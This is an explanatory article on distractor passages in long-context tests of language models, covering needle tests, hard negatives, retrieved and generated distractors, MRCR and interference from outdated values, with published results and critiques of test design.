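# Distractors in Long-Context Tests of Language Models: Building Them, Checking Them and Reading the Results

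## What a distractor test is and why such tests are built

A distractor test is a long-context test that measures whether a language model can find the right passage in a long input, and answer from it, when other passages look right but are not. Developers and researchers use long-context tests to learn how much of a long document, or of a large collection of documents, a model can work with. Early tests hid a fact in unrelated text. Strong models now find such a fact almost every time, so many test builders have replaced some of the unrelated text with passages that could be mistaken for the right one. This makes a test harder but not necessarily better, because a lower score may come from weak reasoning, weak search or a mistake in the test, and much of the work is in telling these causes apart.

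### Tokens, windows and needles

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* equates 128,000 tokens with about 100,000 words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, in its Claude documentation, likens the window to working memory, as opposed to the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Windows have grown fast, from 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023 to 1,050,000 for a 2026 model described on OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra*. The input may fill 922,000 of those tokens, which is more than 2,000 pages at the rate of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens given in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

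A model that can accept 2,000 pages may not use them well. Anthropic warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. The best-known way to measure this is the needle-in-a-haystack test, described in *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023). The tester puts a random fact (the needle) in the middle of a long text (the haystack), asks the model to retrieve it, then repeats this with the needle at other depths and the haystack at other lengths. The result is a grid of scores by length and depth. Greg Kamradt's haystack consisted of essays by Paul Graham, who writes about startups. His needle was a statement that "the best thing to do in San Francisco" was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Kamradt ran the test on GPT-4's 128,000-token version and then on Claude 2.1 in November 2023. The Decoder reported that both models retrieved the fact reliably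 only when it was at the beginning or end of the text.

Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* explains the second result differently. The model had often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer, which Anthropic attributed to a reluctance to rely on a sentence that was plainly out of place. When Anthropic began the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose from 27% to 98%. The model had no such trouble with a line that Graham had really written, wherever its essay stood in the input. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the added words also direct the model to search for one sentence, so the increase does not cleanly isolate the effect of reluctance. Still, a model that could not locate the needle would hardly gain 71 points from a nine-word opening, so at least part of the low score came from how the model was prompted.

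### Why a lone needle is easy to find

*LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) pairs the same needle with the question "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" Nine of the ten words in that question occur in the needle, and probably no other sentence in a collection of essays about startups shares nearly as many. A program that only counted shared words would find the needle without understanding either sentence. This is called lexical matching. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, describes the original test as mostly a measure of lexical matching.

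So the scores rose and stayed high. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (2025) reports that the model and its two smaller versions retrieved the needle at every position in inputs of up to a million tokens. Much weaker systems now get similar results. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes an add-on that fetches text from beyond the part of the input a model is attending to. With it, two ordinary models found all or nearly all of a hundred single needles at every length up to a million tokens. When the models had to tell three keys apart, scores fell to between the high eighties and the mid nineties. *LeRoPE* (2026) tests small models, with only 2.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At the lengths used in training, all of them already scored at the ceiling on single needles, so the paper gives results only for inputs with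 1 to 31 competing key–value pairs.

A plain haystack test can still expose a basic weakness in a model, although it cannot rank two systems that both score 99%. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked models for a person's birth year from a few short statements scattered through unrelated text. Some of the models had a "linear" design, which keeps a running memory instead of looking back at all earlier tokens. With just 500 tokens of unrelated text, every linear model tested scored below the standard Transformers of its size, even though some had matched or beaten those Transformers on ordinary benchmarks.

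Distractors also make a test more realistic. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that few real tasks resemble retrieving a single obvious needle, and *GraphNIAH* (2026) adds that the relevant facts often have to come from several parts of the input. People put material such as five years of annual reports, the drafts of a contract or a company's internal wiki into long contexts. These collections contain many similar passages, and the model has to pick out the right one.

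### The passages in a distractor test

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example. *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces its benchmark, EverMemBench-S, with the question "What was Alex's total income in 2023?" The first three passages below come from that paper, and the others are made up to follow the same pattern.

| Passage | Kind | Effect on the answer |
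|---|---|---|
| In 2023, Alex received a salary of $120k from TechCorp. | Gold evidence | Supplies the first part of the sum |
| Alex also earned $30k from consulting in 2023. | Gold evidence | Brings the total to $150k |
| Alex's 2022 total income was $140k. | Hard negative | None: right person, right quantity, wrong year |
| In 2022, Alex received a salary of $120k from TechCorp. | Hard negative and near-duplicate | None: one digit away from the gold passage |
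| The town library reopened in May after roof repairs. | Random distractor | None |
| Alex's 2023 tax return shows a total income of $150k. | False negative, if the builder labels it a distractor | Supports the answer by itself |
| TechCorp paid Alex a salary of $100k in 2023. | Conflict | Makes $130k as defensible as $150k |

Gold evidence is the passage or set of passages from which the correct answer follows. Here both passages are needed, since neither gives the total alone. A distractor is any added passage that does not help to answer the question. A random distractor is one the builder picked without regard to the question, and a hard negative is one that closely resembles the question or the gold evidence without supporting the answer. A near-duplicate is almost identical to a gold passage but differs in one detail, such as a year, a name or a place in a sequence. Usage varies, which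 matters when comparing published results. Chroma, for example, uses "distractor" only for passages on the needle's topic and calls everything else irrelevant content.

When hard negatives lower a score and the extra length does not explain the drop, researchers call the effect semantic interference, meaning that passages close in meaning to the gold evidence caused the loss. The Alex question shows how this can happen. The 2022 total shares four words with the question ("was", "Alex's", "total" and "income"). The salary passage shares only "in", "2023" and the bare name "Alex", and the consulting passage shares no more. Word matching was enough to answer the San Francisco question, but here it favours the wrong passage.

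The last two rows of the table describe faults in the test. With the conflicting salary in the input, a model that answers $130k is marked wrong even though it read one passage correctly. A passage can also make the expected answer wrong without contradicting either gold passage. For example, if a passage says Alex received $5k in rent in 2023, $150k is no longer the correct total. A false negative, such as the tax return, can make the score too low or too high. If the scorer checks which passages the model relied on, a model that cites the tax return appears to have missed the evidence. If the scorer checks only the final figure, the tax return makes the question easier because the model no longer has to add anything up.

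### Retrievers, and finding versus using

A retriever is a program that ranks documents by their relevance to a question. The classic one, BM25, ranks by shared words. It gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, gives less for each further repetition, and corrects for document length. An embedding model ranks by closeness of meaning. It converts each text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. An embedding model can connect "salary" with "income", which BM25 treats as unrelated words. It may well rank the 2022 total highly too, since changing one digit barely changes the overall meaning. For test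 builders, a retriever is an alternative to a long-context model, because it can pick out a handful of documents so that the model doesn't have to read the rest. Its highest-ranked wrong results are also natural hard negatives for a test. When a retriever chooses a model's input, that input will contain many hard negatives, because the retriever selects documents that resemble the question.

Even with clean passages, a model can answer wrongly because it failed to locate the right passages (evidence access) or because it located them but did not answer correctly from them (evidence use). A model that answers $120k has probably missed the consulting passage, which is a failure of access. One that quotes both gold passages and then answers $160k has found the evidence but added incorrectly. An answer of $140k could come from either kind of failure. The model may never have found the 2023 passages,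 or it may have found them but used the 2022 total because that passage contained the word "total". Because the final figure alone cannot distinguish these cases, some tests require more than an answer. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), for example, a model must also cite the needles that support its answer.

### One irrelevant sentence

Language models can be distracted even when the input is short. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, all of which at least one of their prompting methods could solve. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father 20 years ago, which doesn't affect the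 answer of 24.

The researchers varied the sentence in many ways and sampled 4,000 of the resulting problems. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, had solved 95% of the original problems but solved only 72.4% of the altered versions. For only 6% of the original problems, this method gave the right answer with every sentence the researchers tried. The best of the basic methods did so for 18%. Sentences on the problem's own topic reduced accuracy more than sentences about something else (to 63.1% against 80.7%), an early sign that resemblance matters. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%.

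These models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current one would perform. However, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still found models significantly sensitive to irrelevant context, both in the steps they chose and in their arithmetic. The 2023 study is useful for long-context work because its problems were only a few sentences long. Length therefore cannot have caused the drop, and the model had nothing to search for, so the errors came from choosing the wrong facts to use.

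### What the builder has to decide

Turning the Alex question into a real test takes several decisions, and readers of the result should ask how the builder made them. The builder can draw the wrong passages at random from a corpus, take them from a retriever's top results, or have a language model write plausible ones. Some may be near-duplicates that differ from the gold evidence only in a version number or a place in the order. The builder also has to check that the passages really are wrong, because one like the tax return would spoil the question. Collision testing does this by searching the corpus for passages close to the gold evidence and sorting each one into conflict, hard negative or false negative.

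Adding distractor passages also makes the input longer, and either change could lower the score. Telling the two effects apart requires a matched control, which is a comparison input with the same length and number of passages that differs only in the kind of distractor. The builder also has to decide how many distractors to add and whether to include documents from other fields. Medical abstracts around Alex's pay records might confuse a model, or they might make the pay records easier to spot. Finally, the builder should check whether a program that only matches words could pass.

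The last step is scoring. A test can give credit for the right total, the right passages or both, and it often uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

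## Choosing where the distractors come from

A test builder can get wrong passages for the Alex question in four ways: run a retriever over a real collection and keep the wrong passages it returns, write them by hand, have a language model draft them for people to correct, or fill in a template. The choice affects what the test measures, and each method tends to introduce its own faults.

### Passages that a retriever ranks highly

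Many applications answer questions from a document collection far too large for any context window. A retriever picks the documents and the model reads them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Distractors from a real retriever therefore test whether a model can handle the input that a search system would give it.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Haystack Engineering*, did this on a large scale with a benchmark called HaystackCraft. Their collection was all of English Wikipedia as of April 2025, nearly seven million articles joined by 97 million links. They took 500 questions from two existing sets, after removing ambiguous or outdated ones by hand. A fifth of the questions need one article, and the rest, called multi-hop questions, need two to four. To answer "What continent is the country encompassing Luahoko located in?", for example, a reader must learn from one article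 that Luahoko is in Tonga and then look up Tonga.

The researchers built each input by putting in all the gold articles, then adding other articles in the order the retriever ranked them until the input reached a set size, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model therefore always had all the evidence. In a real system it would often lack some of it, since even the best retriever in the study found only 77% of the needed articles in its top 160.

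The study compared BM25, a word-matching ("sparse") retriever; Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, an embedding ("dense") model; and a hybrid that merges their rankings. The hybrid scores each article by summing 1/(k + rank) over the two lists, where k is a constant, so an article near the top of both lists usually ranks above one that tops a single list.

Each retriever also had a graph-based version, which reordered the results using Wikipedia's links. The method, Personalized PageRank, models a reader who starts at one of the retriever's top five or ten articles, keeps clicking random links, and occasionally jumps back to a starting article. The articles this reader would visit most often move up the list. The Tonga article may share few words with the Luahoko question, but the Luahoko article probably links to it.

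Li and colleagues scored answers by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of words in the model's answer that occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of words in the reference answer that occur in the model's. They tested 12 models this way, and 15 across all their experiments, though a workshop abstract of the work mentions only 10. The table shows scores at 128,000 tokens, on a scale of 0 to 100, with the articles in the retriever's order. The averages are calculated from the paper's scores for each model.

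| Source of distractors | Average of 12 models | Llama-3.1-70B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gold articles only) | 67.7 | 67.7 | 76.0 |
| BM25 | 52.6 | 30.7 | 67.6 |
| Embedding model | 50.1 | 25.9 | 67.0 |
| Hybrid | 49.6 | 25.1 | 67.9 |
| BM25 with graph reranking | 55.7 | 37.1 | 69.9 |
| Embedding model with graph reranking | 53.7 | 33.4 | 69.0 |
| Hybrid with graph reranking | 55.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 |

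Every model lost points. With BM25's distractors, o4-mini lost 8 and Llama-3.1-70B lost 37. The choice of retriever mattered less than the choice of model. The embedding model's distractors lowered the average score by 2.5 points more than BM25's. For o4-mini the gap was only 0.6 points, which means little on 500 questions, but all 12 models did worse with the embedding model's distractors at this length, which is better evidence of a difference. This is probably because BM25 retrieves articles that share words with the question but are about something else, while an embedding model retrieves articles on the right subject that lack the right fact.

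A retriever also sets the order of the articles, including where the gold evidence appears. A good retriever puts the gold articles near the top, where some models read more reliably. To separate the effect of order from the effect of distractor choice, Li and colleagues repeated the test with the articles shuffled, averaging over three random orders. Gemma-3-27B's score with BM25's distractors fell from 51.7 to 38.9, while o4-mini's hardly changed. With the articles shuffled, all 12 models still did worse with the embedding model's distractors than with BM25's, by 3.1 points on average. So the embedding model picks harder articles, regardless of their order.

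The paper's largest reported gain from graph reranking, 44%, comes from one model and one retriever. Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 25.1 to 36.2 with graph reranking of the hybrid retriever's results. With the articles shuffled, it rose from 28.8 to 33.2, a gain of 15%, so much of the 44% probably came from moving the gold articles within the context. Over all 12 models, graph reranking of the hybrid retriever's results added 5.5 points in ranked order and 4.6 in shuffled order.

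Li and colleagues think that graph reranking helps because it pushes down articles that resemble the question but have no links to the relevant ones. Another possible explanation is that some of the linked articles may contain the needed facts, since articles that link to each other often repeat each other's facts. The researchers describe a manual check of the questions but not of the added articles. A page about Tonga's islands that mentions the continent, for example, would be a false negative and would make the question easier. Any test with retrieved distractors runs this risk, and the risk grows as the retriever improves, because a better retriever finds more documents that answer the question.

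HaystackCraft also has no condition with randomly chosen articles, so it cannot show how much of the 15-point average loss comes from resemblance and how much from length. *UNREAL* (2026), a paper about using one model both to retrieve passages and to read long inputs, makes that comparison on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share few words with the needles. The gold passage was always present, and retrieved distractors lowered the score more than the same number of random ones. The gap grew as more distractors were added.

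### Noise from the model's own queries

An AI agent often searches more than once, rewriting its query after reading the first results, and a bad rewrite brings in bad documents. Li and colleagues tested this with 100 questions and eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each round, the model read the input, summarised what it had found and wrote a refined question. The retriever then ranked Wikipedia articles for that question, and the top ones filled the next input. The model answered after one, two or three rounds.

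One of their examples asks "What body of water is by the place John Dury died?" Gemma-3-12B read that Dury was born in Edinburgh and mistook it for the place where he died. Its refined question asked about the water near Edinburgh, "where John Dury died", which moved articles about Edinburgh up the ranking. The model didn't correct the mistake and answered with the Firth of Forth.

More rounds generally made scores worse. The table shows F1 for three models, with BM25 and graph reranking as the retriever.

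| Model | Gold articles only, 1 round | Gold articles only, 3 rounds | 128,000 tokens, 1 round | 128,000 tokens, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 69.1 | 69.7 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.9 | 40.8 | 72.5 | 40.7 |

GPT-5 mini lost 39 points over three rounds with no distractors in the input, so distracting documents cannot explain the drop. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 7 points over the extra rounds with gold articles alone and 12 to 15 points at 128,000 tokens. This suggests that noise the models generate themselves adds to the loss, although 100 questions is a small sample.

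Some of the loss comes from the test's design, because each later round gives the model its own latest question instead of the original. When asked what year the Brazilian republic was formed, GPT-5 added "on what date" to the question and finally answered 15 November 1889. The reference answer was 1889, so one of the three words matched and the F1 was 50. GPT-5 mini turned another question into multiple choice and answered "A". A real agent would normally keep the user's request in its context and avoid errors like these.

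Li and colleagues also let the models stop early, and none reliably beat its own single-round score. They advise practitioners to prefer a larger context over more rounds. Their design favours that conclusion, because the gold articles were in the input from the start, so a second search had nothing left to find. Agents search again mostly because the first search missed something. The test can therefore measure the harm from another search but not the benefit.

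### Sentences written by hand

Writing distractors by hand lets the builder decide exactly how each one differs from the gold evidence, which isn't possible with retrieved articles. For its 2025 report, Chroma took a needle about writing advice and wrote four altered versions of it. The question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the needle's answer was to write every week. The last column below shows how many of the question's 12 different words each sentence contains.

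| Sentence | Advice it gives | Why it is wrong | Question words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | Write every week | It is the right answer | 9 |
| Distractor 1 | Write every day | It came from a professor | 8 |
| Distractor 2 | Five different styles | It was the worst advice | 10 |
| Distractor 3 | Three different styles | The classmate was from high school | 10 |
| Distractor 4 | Four different styles | The writer no longer thinks it the best | 11 |

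Chroma's team compared three conditions: the needle alone, the needle with one distractor, and the needle with all four distractors. The distractors were placed at random in the long text. The team used eight input lengths and 11 needle positions, though not all of the report's 18 models could take part in every experiment. They chose a needle that models found easily without distractors. Since four sentences add almost nothing to a long input, a drop in performance between conditions at the same length must come from the distractors.

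One distractor was enough to lower accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors did more harm than others, and the differences grew as the input got longer. When Chroma put the needle into a collection of research papers, distractor 3 caused the largest decline. Distractors 2 and 3 turned up most often in the wrong answers. Word matching explains part of this, because the needle has "tip" and "received" where the question has "advice" and "got", and distractors 2, 3 and 4 all copy the question's wording. It doesn't explain why distractor 4, which shares the most words with the question, misled models less often than 2 and 3. Perhaps "but not anymore" shows more clearly than a mention of high school that a sentence doesn't answer the question.

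Chroma could trace errors to particular sentences because each of its four distractors gives different advice. If a model answered "three different styles", Chroma could tell which sentence had misled it. Test builders can do the same without extra work.

The failed answers also differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to abstain when uncertain, stating that they could find no answer. GPT models had the highest rate of confident wrong answers. An accuracy score counts both as failures, but someone looking up a contract clause would much rather hear that the model found nothing than get the clause from the wrong contract.

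The experiment's main weakness is that it uses very little text. Chroma wrote distractors for one needle in each of two topics, eight sentences in all. Results like the ranking of distractor 3 above distractor 4 might change with slightly different wording. The experiment is good evidence that a few well-chosen sentences can lower scores and that some do more harm than others, but it cannot show which kinds of alteration are generally the most harmful.

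### Drafts by a model, corrected by people

Writing distractors by hand for hundreds of questions takes a lot of work. Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to draft them for *LV-Eval*, a benchmark with 11 sets of questions in English and Chinese and inputs from 16,000 to 256,000 words. Six of the sets contain these distractors, which the researchers call confusing facts. Given a question and its answer, GPT-4 wrote two statements close to the original fact. Human annotators revised the statements, and the researchers inserted each one between two sentences at a random point in the input.

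The annotators had to catch drafts that contradicted the original fact and drafts too unlike it to confuse anybody. In the paper's example, GPT-4 wrote that Albert Einstein was an Italian astronomer, which contradicted the original fact, so an annotator changed the name to Albert Beverley. The change removes the contradiction, but it also makes the sentence easier to dismiss because it is now about somebody else. Two linguistics students reviewed 557 instances in three days, which is modest labour for building a benchmark.

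Yuan and colleagues then tested several models with and without the confusing facts, and the effect varied. On an English set with inputs of 16,000 words, ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, fell from 41.5 to 32.0, while the others lost between 0.5 and 4.9 points. On a multi-hop set built from Wikipedia, the same model lost only 1.4 points, and another, Yi-6B, gained 2.6. Adding generated distractors evidently does not always make a test harder, so a builder has to measure whether it does.

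In the English set, confusing facts lowered ChatGLM3-6B's score by 9.5 points at 16,000 words but by almost nothing at 64,000. The model's window held only 32,000 tokens, so the researchers cut out the middle of anything longer, which removed some of the confusing facts. Its score without confusing facts had also fallen to 14, so it had less room to drop. The smaller loss therefore does not mean that the model resisted distraction better in longer inputs.

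LV-Eval's needle tests show how much results can depend on a single distractor. Each test asks one question 200 times, with the needle in a different position each time. In the Chinese version at 16,000 words, a confusing fact about David Beckham misled Llama-3-8B every time. In the English version, a different confusing fact misled the same model in 32% of its answers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that resistance to interference may vary with the language, but with only one question per language, the difference could equally come from the two confusing facts.

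The researchers also replaced key names and phrases throughout the text, question and answer, so that models could not answer from memory. This made confusing facts more harmful. LongChat-7B scored 65.5 on the English needle test at 16,000 words. Confusing facts alone lowered its score to 56.9, replacements alone to 42.3, and both together to 9.2. A model that remembers the true fact can probably ignore a misleading one, so distractors about a well-known subject may look weaker than they are.

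These models are now far behind current ones, but variants of the workflow are still in use. Some builders rely on the prompt to prevent contradictions. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), for example, instructs the model to write a distracting document without changing the correct answer. This reduces contradictions but cannot guarantee that there are none.

### Records built from a template

Filling in a template can produce hundreds of distractors that all differ from the gold evidence in the same way. The result resembles a database, a log or a stack of forms, and tests whether a model can pick one record out of many that look alike. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) used templates to compare types of distractor at a fixed input size.

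Each input contained 300 short records, one of them gold, and was about 20,000 tokens long. The questions were about characters from popular novels, such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" The gold record contained the answer, Dragonstone, and the model had to return the answer and the record's ID number. The researchers padded all the distractor records to the same word count and balanced the gold record's position across the beginning, middle and end. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each of 60 questions under all four conditions in the table.

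Name overlap in the table measures how similar a distractor's name is to the name in the question. It is the number of three-letter pieces the two names share, divided by the number of distinct pieces in the two names combined. The counts of correct answers are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Distractor records | Name overlap | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 0.004 | 1.000 (51 of 51) | 1.000 (60 of 60) |
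| Other facts from the same fictional world | 0.005 | 1.000 (36 of 36) | 1.000 (60 of 60) |
| Same format, different person | 0.010 | 0.889 (32 of 36) | 0.967 (58 of 60) |
| Same format, same surname (near-alias) | 0.317 | 1.000 (32 of 32) | 0.983 (59 of 60) |

Claude made no mistakes with the near-alias records, about people such as Robert and Renly Baratheon, although these look like the most dangerous distractors. All its mistakes involved records about people whose names were nothing like Stannis Baratheon's. A builder who had ranked distractors by name overlap would have rated those records as harmless as notes on unrelated objects, partly because name overlap ignores the rest of the sentence. In the same-format condition, the resemblance is in the rest of the sentence, since every record states what somebody's castle is.

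That explains why same-format records did harm, but not why near-alias records did less harm. Near-alias records use the same template and also share a surname, so they should be at least as confusing. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name remains a useful cue, but say they did not test this. Their explanation is unsatisfying because both names differ in the same-format records, which gives the model even more cues. The near-alias records may also have been less varied. No family in these novels has 299 members, so the set must have repeated or invented names, and a recurring name might be easier to rule out.

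The difference may also be chance. Claude's score of 0.889 reflects four wrong answers out of 36. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed because of rate limits and timeouts, and the researchers warn that the remaining answers may underrepresent the hardest cases. The only statistically significant comparison in the study was the drop from unrelated records to same-format ones, which was 11.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 22.2). The researchers did not test same-format against near-alias records directly. If four errors were distributed at random among Claude's 68 valid answers in those two conditions, all four would be in the same-format group about 7% of the time. For GPT-4.1 the difference is two errors against one. A third model, Gemma 3 (12B), returned only 72 valid answers from 1,840 calls, too few to support a conclusion.

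Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model failed to access the evidence or failed to use it. Claude's rate of citing the right record fell to 0.889 along with its accuracy, which points to a failure to access the evidence. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, even when its answer was wrong, so its three errors were failures to use the evidence.

Templates also make it easy to produce conflicts by accident. In a separate experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a sentence giving a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 others and asked Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, for the code. When the other sentences gave numbers under a different label, such as "backup code", the model was always right. When they differed from the gold sentence only in the number, accuracy fell to between 0% and 7%. Nothing in those inputs marked one code as the right one, so with 20 distractors there were 21 equally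 good answers, and a random guess would be correct about 5% of the time. The researchers nonetheless treat the drop as a sign of how harmful similar distractors are.

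## Using near-duplicates that differ only in order or version

A builder can fix the secret-code test while keeping the codes just as similar by adding a rule that picks out one of them, such as "the third code" or "the latest code". Every other code is then a near-duplicate that is wrong only because of its place in the sequence. The rule has to appear in the prompt, because otherwise nothing indicates that a later entry replaces an earlier one rather than contradicting it.

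To pass a test like this, a model has to find the copies of a request and keep track of their order. Similarity alone isn't enough. BM25 gives four copies of the same request the same score, and an embedding model maps them to the same vector, so neither retriever can distinguish the third copy from the fourth.

### Counting identical requests

The best-known example is MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution. Co-reference is the link between an expression and what it refers to, and here the model must work out which earlier reply "the third poem about tapirs" refers to. In *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard, Mai and Attia (2025) trace the task to Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 and to *Michelangelo*, a benchmark that Vodrahalli and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the same year. Google scored some later Gemini models on an internal version, and OpenAI released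 a public one alongside GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

For each input, the tester generates a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking an assistant for short pieces of writing, such as a riddle about cars or a formal letter about erasers. One of the requests occurs two, four or eight times in identical words, each time with a different reply. The last message asks for one of those replies by number and gives a random string of ten characters that the model must put in front of its answer.

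Here is a made-up miniature with four identical requests. A real input has far more turns between them, and the replies are much longer.

| Turn | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a poem about tapirs | Soft nose, slow feet, a tapir. |
| 2 | Write a short story about tapirs | A tapir lost its hat and found a friend. |
| 3 | Write a poem about tapirs | A tapir dreams of mangoes. |
| 4 | Write a poem about frogs | Frogs sing until the rain stops. |
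| 5 | Write a poem about tapirs | Night falls and the tapir swims. |
| 6 | Write a poem about tapirs | The tapir wades home at dawn. |

Suppose the last message asks for the third poem about tapirs, with the string x7Kq2LmP9a in front. The right answer is the string followed by the reply from turn 5. A model that counts every text about tapirs reaches three at turn 3 and returns the mango poem. A model that counts every poem reaches three at turn 4 and returns the poem about frogs. OpenAI says the task is hard because of both kinds of near miss, the wrong genre and the wrong animal.

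A program gives zero to any answer without the string. Otherwise it removes the string and compares the rest with the stored reply using Python's SequenceMatcher. SequenceMatcher finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then the longest shared runs on either side of it, and so on. The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of characters in the shared runs and T is the total number of characters in both texts. The mango poem has 26 characters and the right poem has 32. They share " tapir " with its two spaces (seven characters), "ms" (two) and the full stop, so M is 10 and the score is 20/58, or 0.34.

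A model that returned the wrong poem would therefore outscore one that returned the right poem but omitted the string. In the real test, a wrong reply usually earns less credit because two different long texts rarely share long runs of characters. But an average score still combines errors in counting, copying and following instructions, and only the first two have much to do with long contexts.

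In 2025 Mai and Attia ran 11 models on 100 of OpenAI's inputs, each up to 128,000 words long, and the scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.26. If the sample had equal numbers of inputs with two, four and eight copies, a model that found every copy and then picked one at random would have scored at least 0.29. So besides losing count, the models probably often missed copies, left out the string or failed to reproduce the text. GPT-4.1, which scored 0.21, got 0.88 on questions about a single paragraph hidden among randomly sampled ones, although that task also needs only a short answer. Mai and Attia point out that MRCR is computationally simple. A few lines of code could collect the matching requests and return the reply after the third.

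### Asking for the latest value

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, remove the counting and ask only for the most recent entry. They took the idea from proactive interference in psychology, where things a person learned earlier disrupt the recall of newer ones. For example, if a hospital log gives a patient's blood pressure as 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, the current value is 125 and the other two are distractors.

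In the test, the model reads a stream of entries, each made of a key and a value. The keys are categories, and the values are words from those categories. A stream might begin with Braque for visual art, a hook remover for tools and then Pollock for visual art. There are 46 keys. Each gets the same number of updates, from 3 to 400, in a shuffled order that never updates the same key twice in a row. The prompt names the keys before the stream and asks for their current values after it. Accuracy is the share of the 46 final values that the model gets right. At 400 updates per key, the input contains 18,354 outdated entries.

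Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly, following a − b·log(n), where n is the number of updates per key and a and b are constants for each model. Each doubling of n therefore lowered accuracy by about the same number of points, whether from 10 updates to 20 or from 200 to 400. Wang and Sun saw this pattern in models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, though larger models declined more slowly. At 400 updates, the largest models still did fairly well, while all but one model in the next size group had dropped to zero.

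With few updates, wrong answers were mostly values from just before the final one. With more updates, they came from earlier in the sequence, and with the most updates they were often the earliest values or words that had never appeared. Models also described the task correctly, including the fact that the answer came last, but this did not improve their accuracy. So they failed to locate the right entry, even though they understood the question.

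The order of the updates also mattered. When Wang and Sun presented them in strict sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. A builder who tested only one order could conclude either that models decline gradually or that they are reliable up to a limit, depending on the order chosen.

Wang and Sun argue that interference, not length, causes the decline, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. In the main experiment the input grew with every update, so length and interference rose together. In the fixed-length experiment they kept the stream the same and changed how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two keys and below 5% with all 46. This rules out length as the cause of that drop, but the number of outdated entries for each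 key also stayed the same, while the number of lookups the model had to do in one answer increased. A matched control would ask for one key throughout and replace some of its old updates with updates to other keys, so that only the number of competing entries differed.

An instruction to forget all earlier updates to a key, placed shortly before the last stretch of the stream, raised scores by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered around the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results with a cruder trick. They inserted a fake exchange 120 updates before the end, in which a user asked for the current values, an assistant gave made-up ones, and a new task began. With this, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The trick is of little use outside the test because real tasks often need the older entries too.

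The paper treats the limit as inherent to the transformer design behind today's language models. That is a strong conclusion to draw from experiments that ended in May 2025, and later MRCR results make a permanent limit look doubtful.

### The scores developers publish, and the ones they don't

*Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Brazilian models, uses MRCR instead of plain needle tests because most current models score above 98% on those. The scores below are for MRCR v2, the second version of OpenAI's test. The scores for 256,000 tokens come from Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 2*. The others come from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra and are for inputs with eight identical requests.

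| Model | 256,000 tokens | 256,000 to 512,000 | 512,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra reproduced the right one of eight replies almost every time, from inputs as long as several novels. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI might have "vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" with the technology. The scores are the best across all effort settings, so a user on a lower setting may see worse results.

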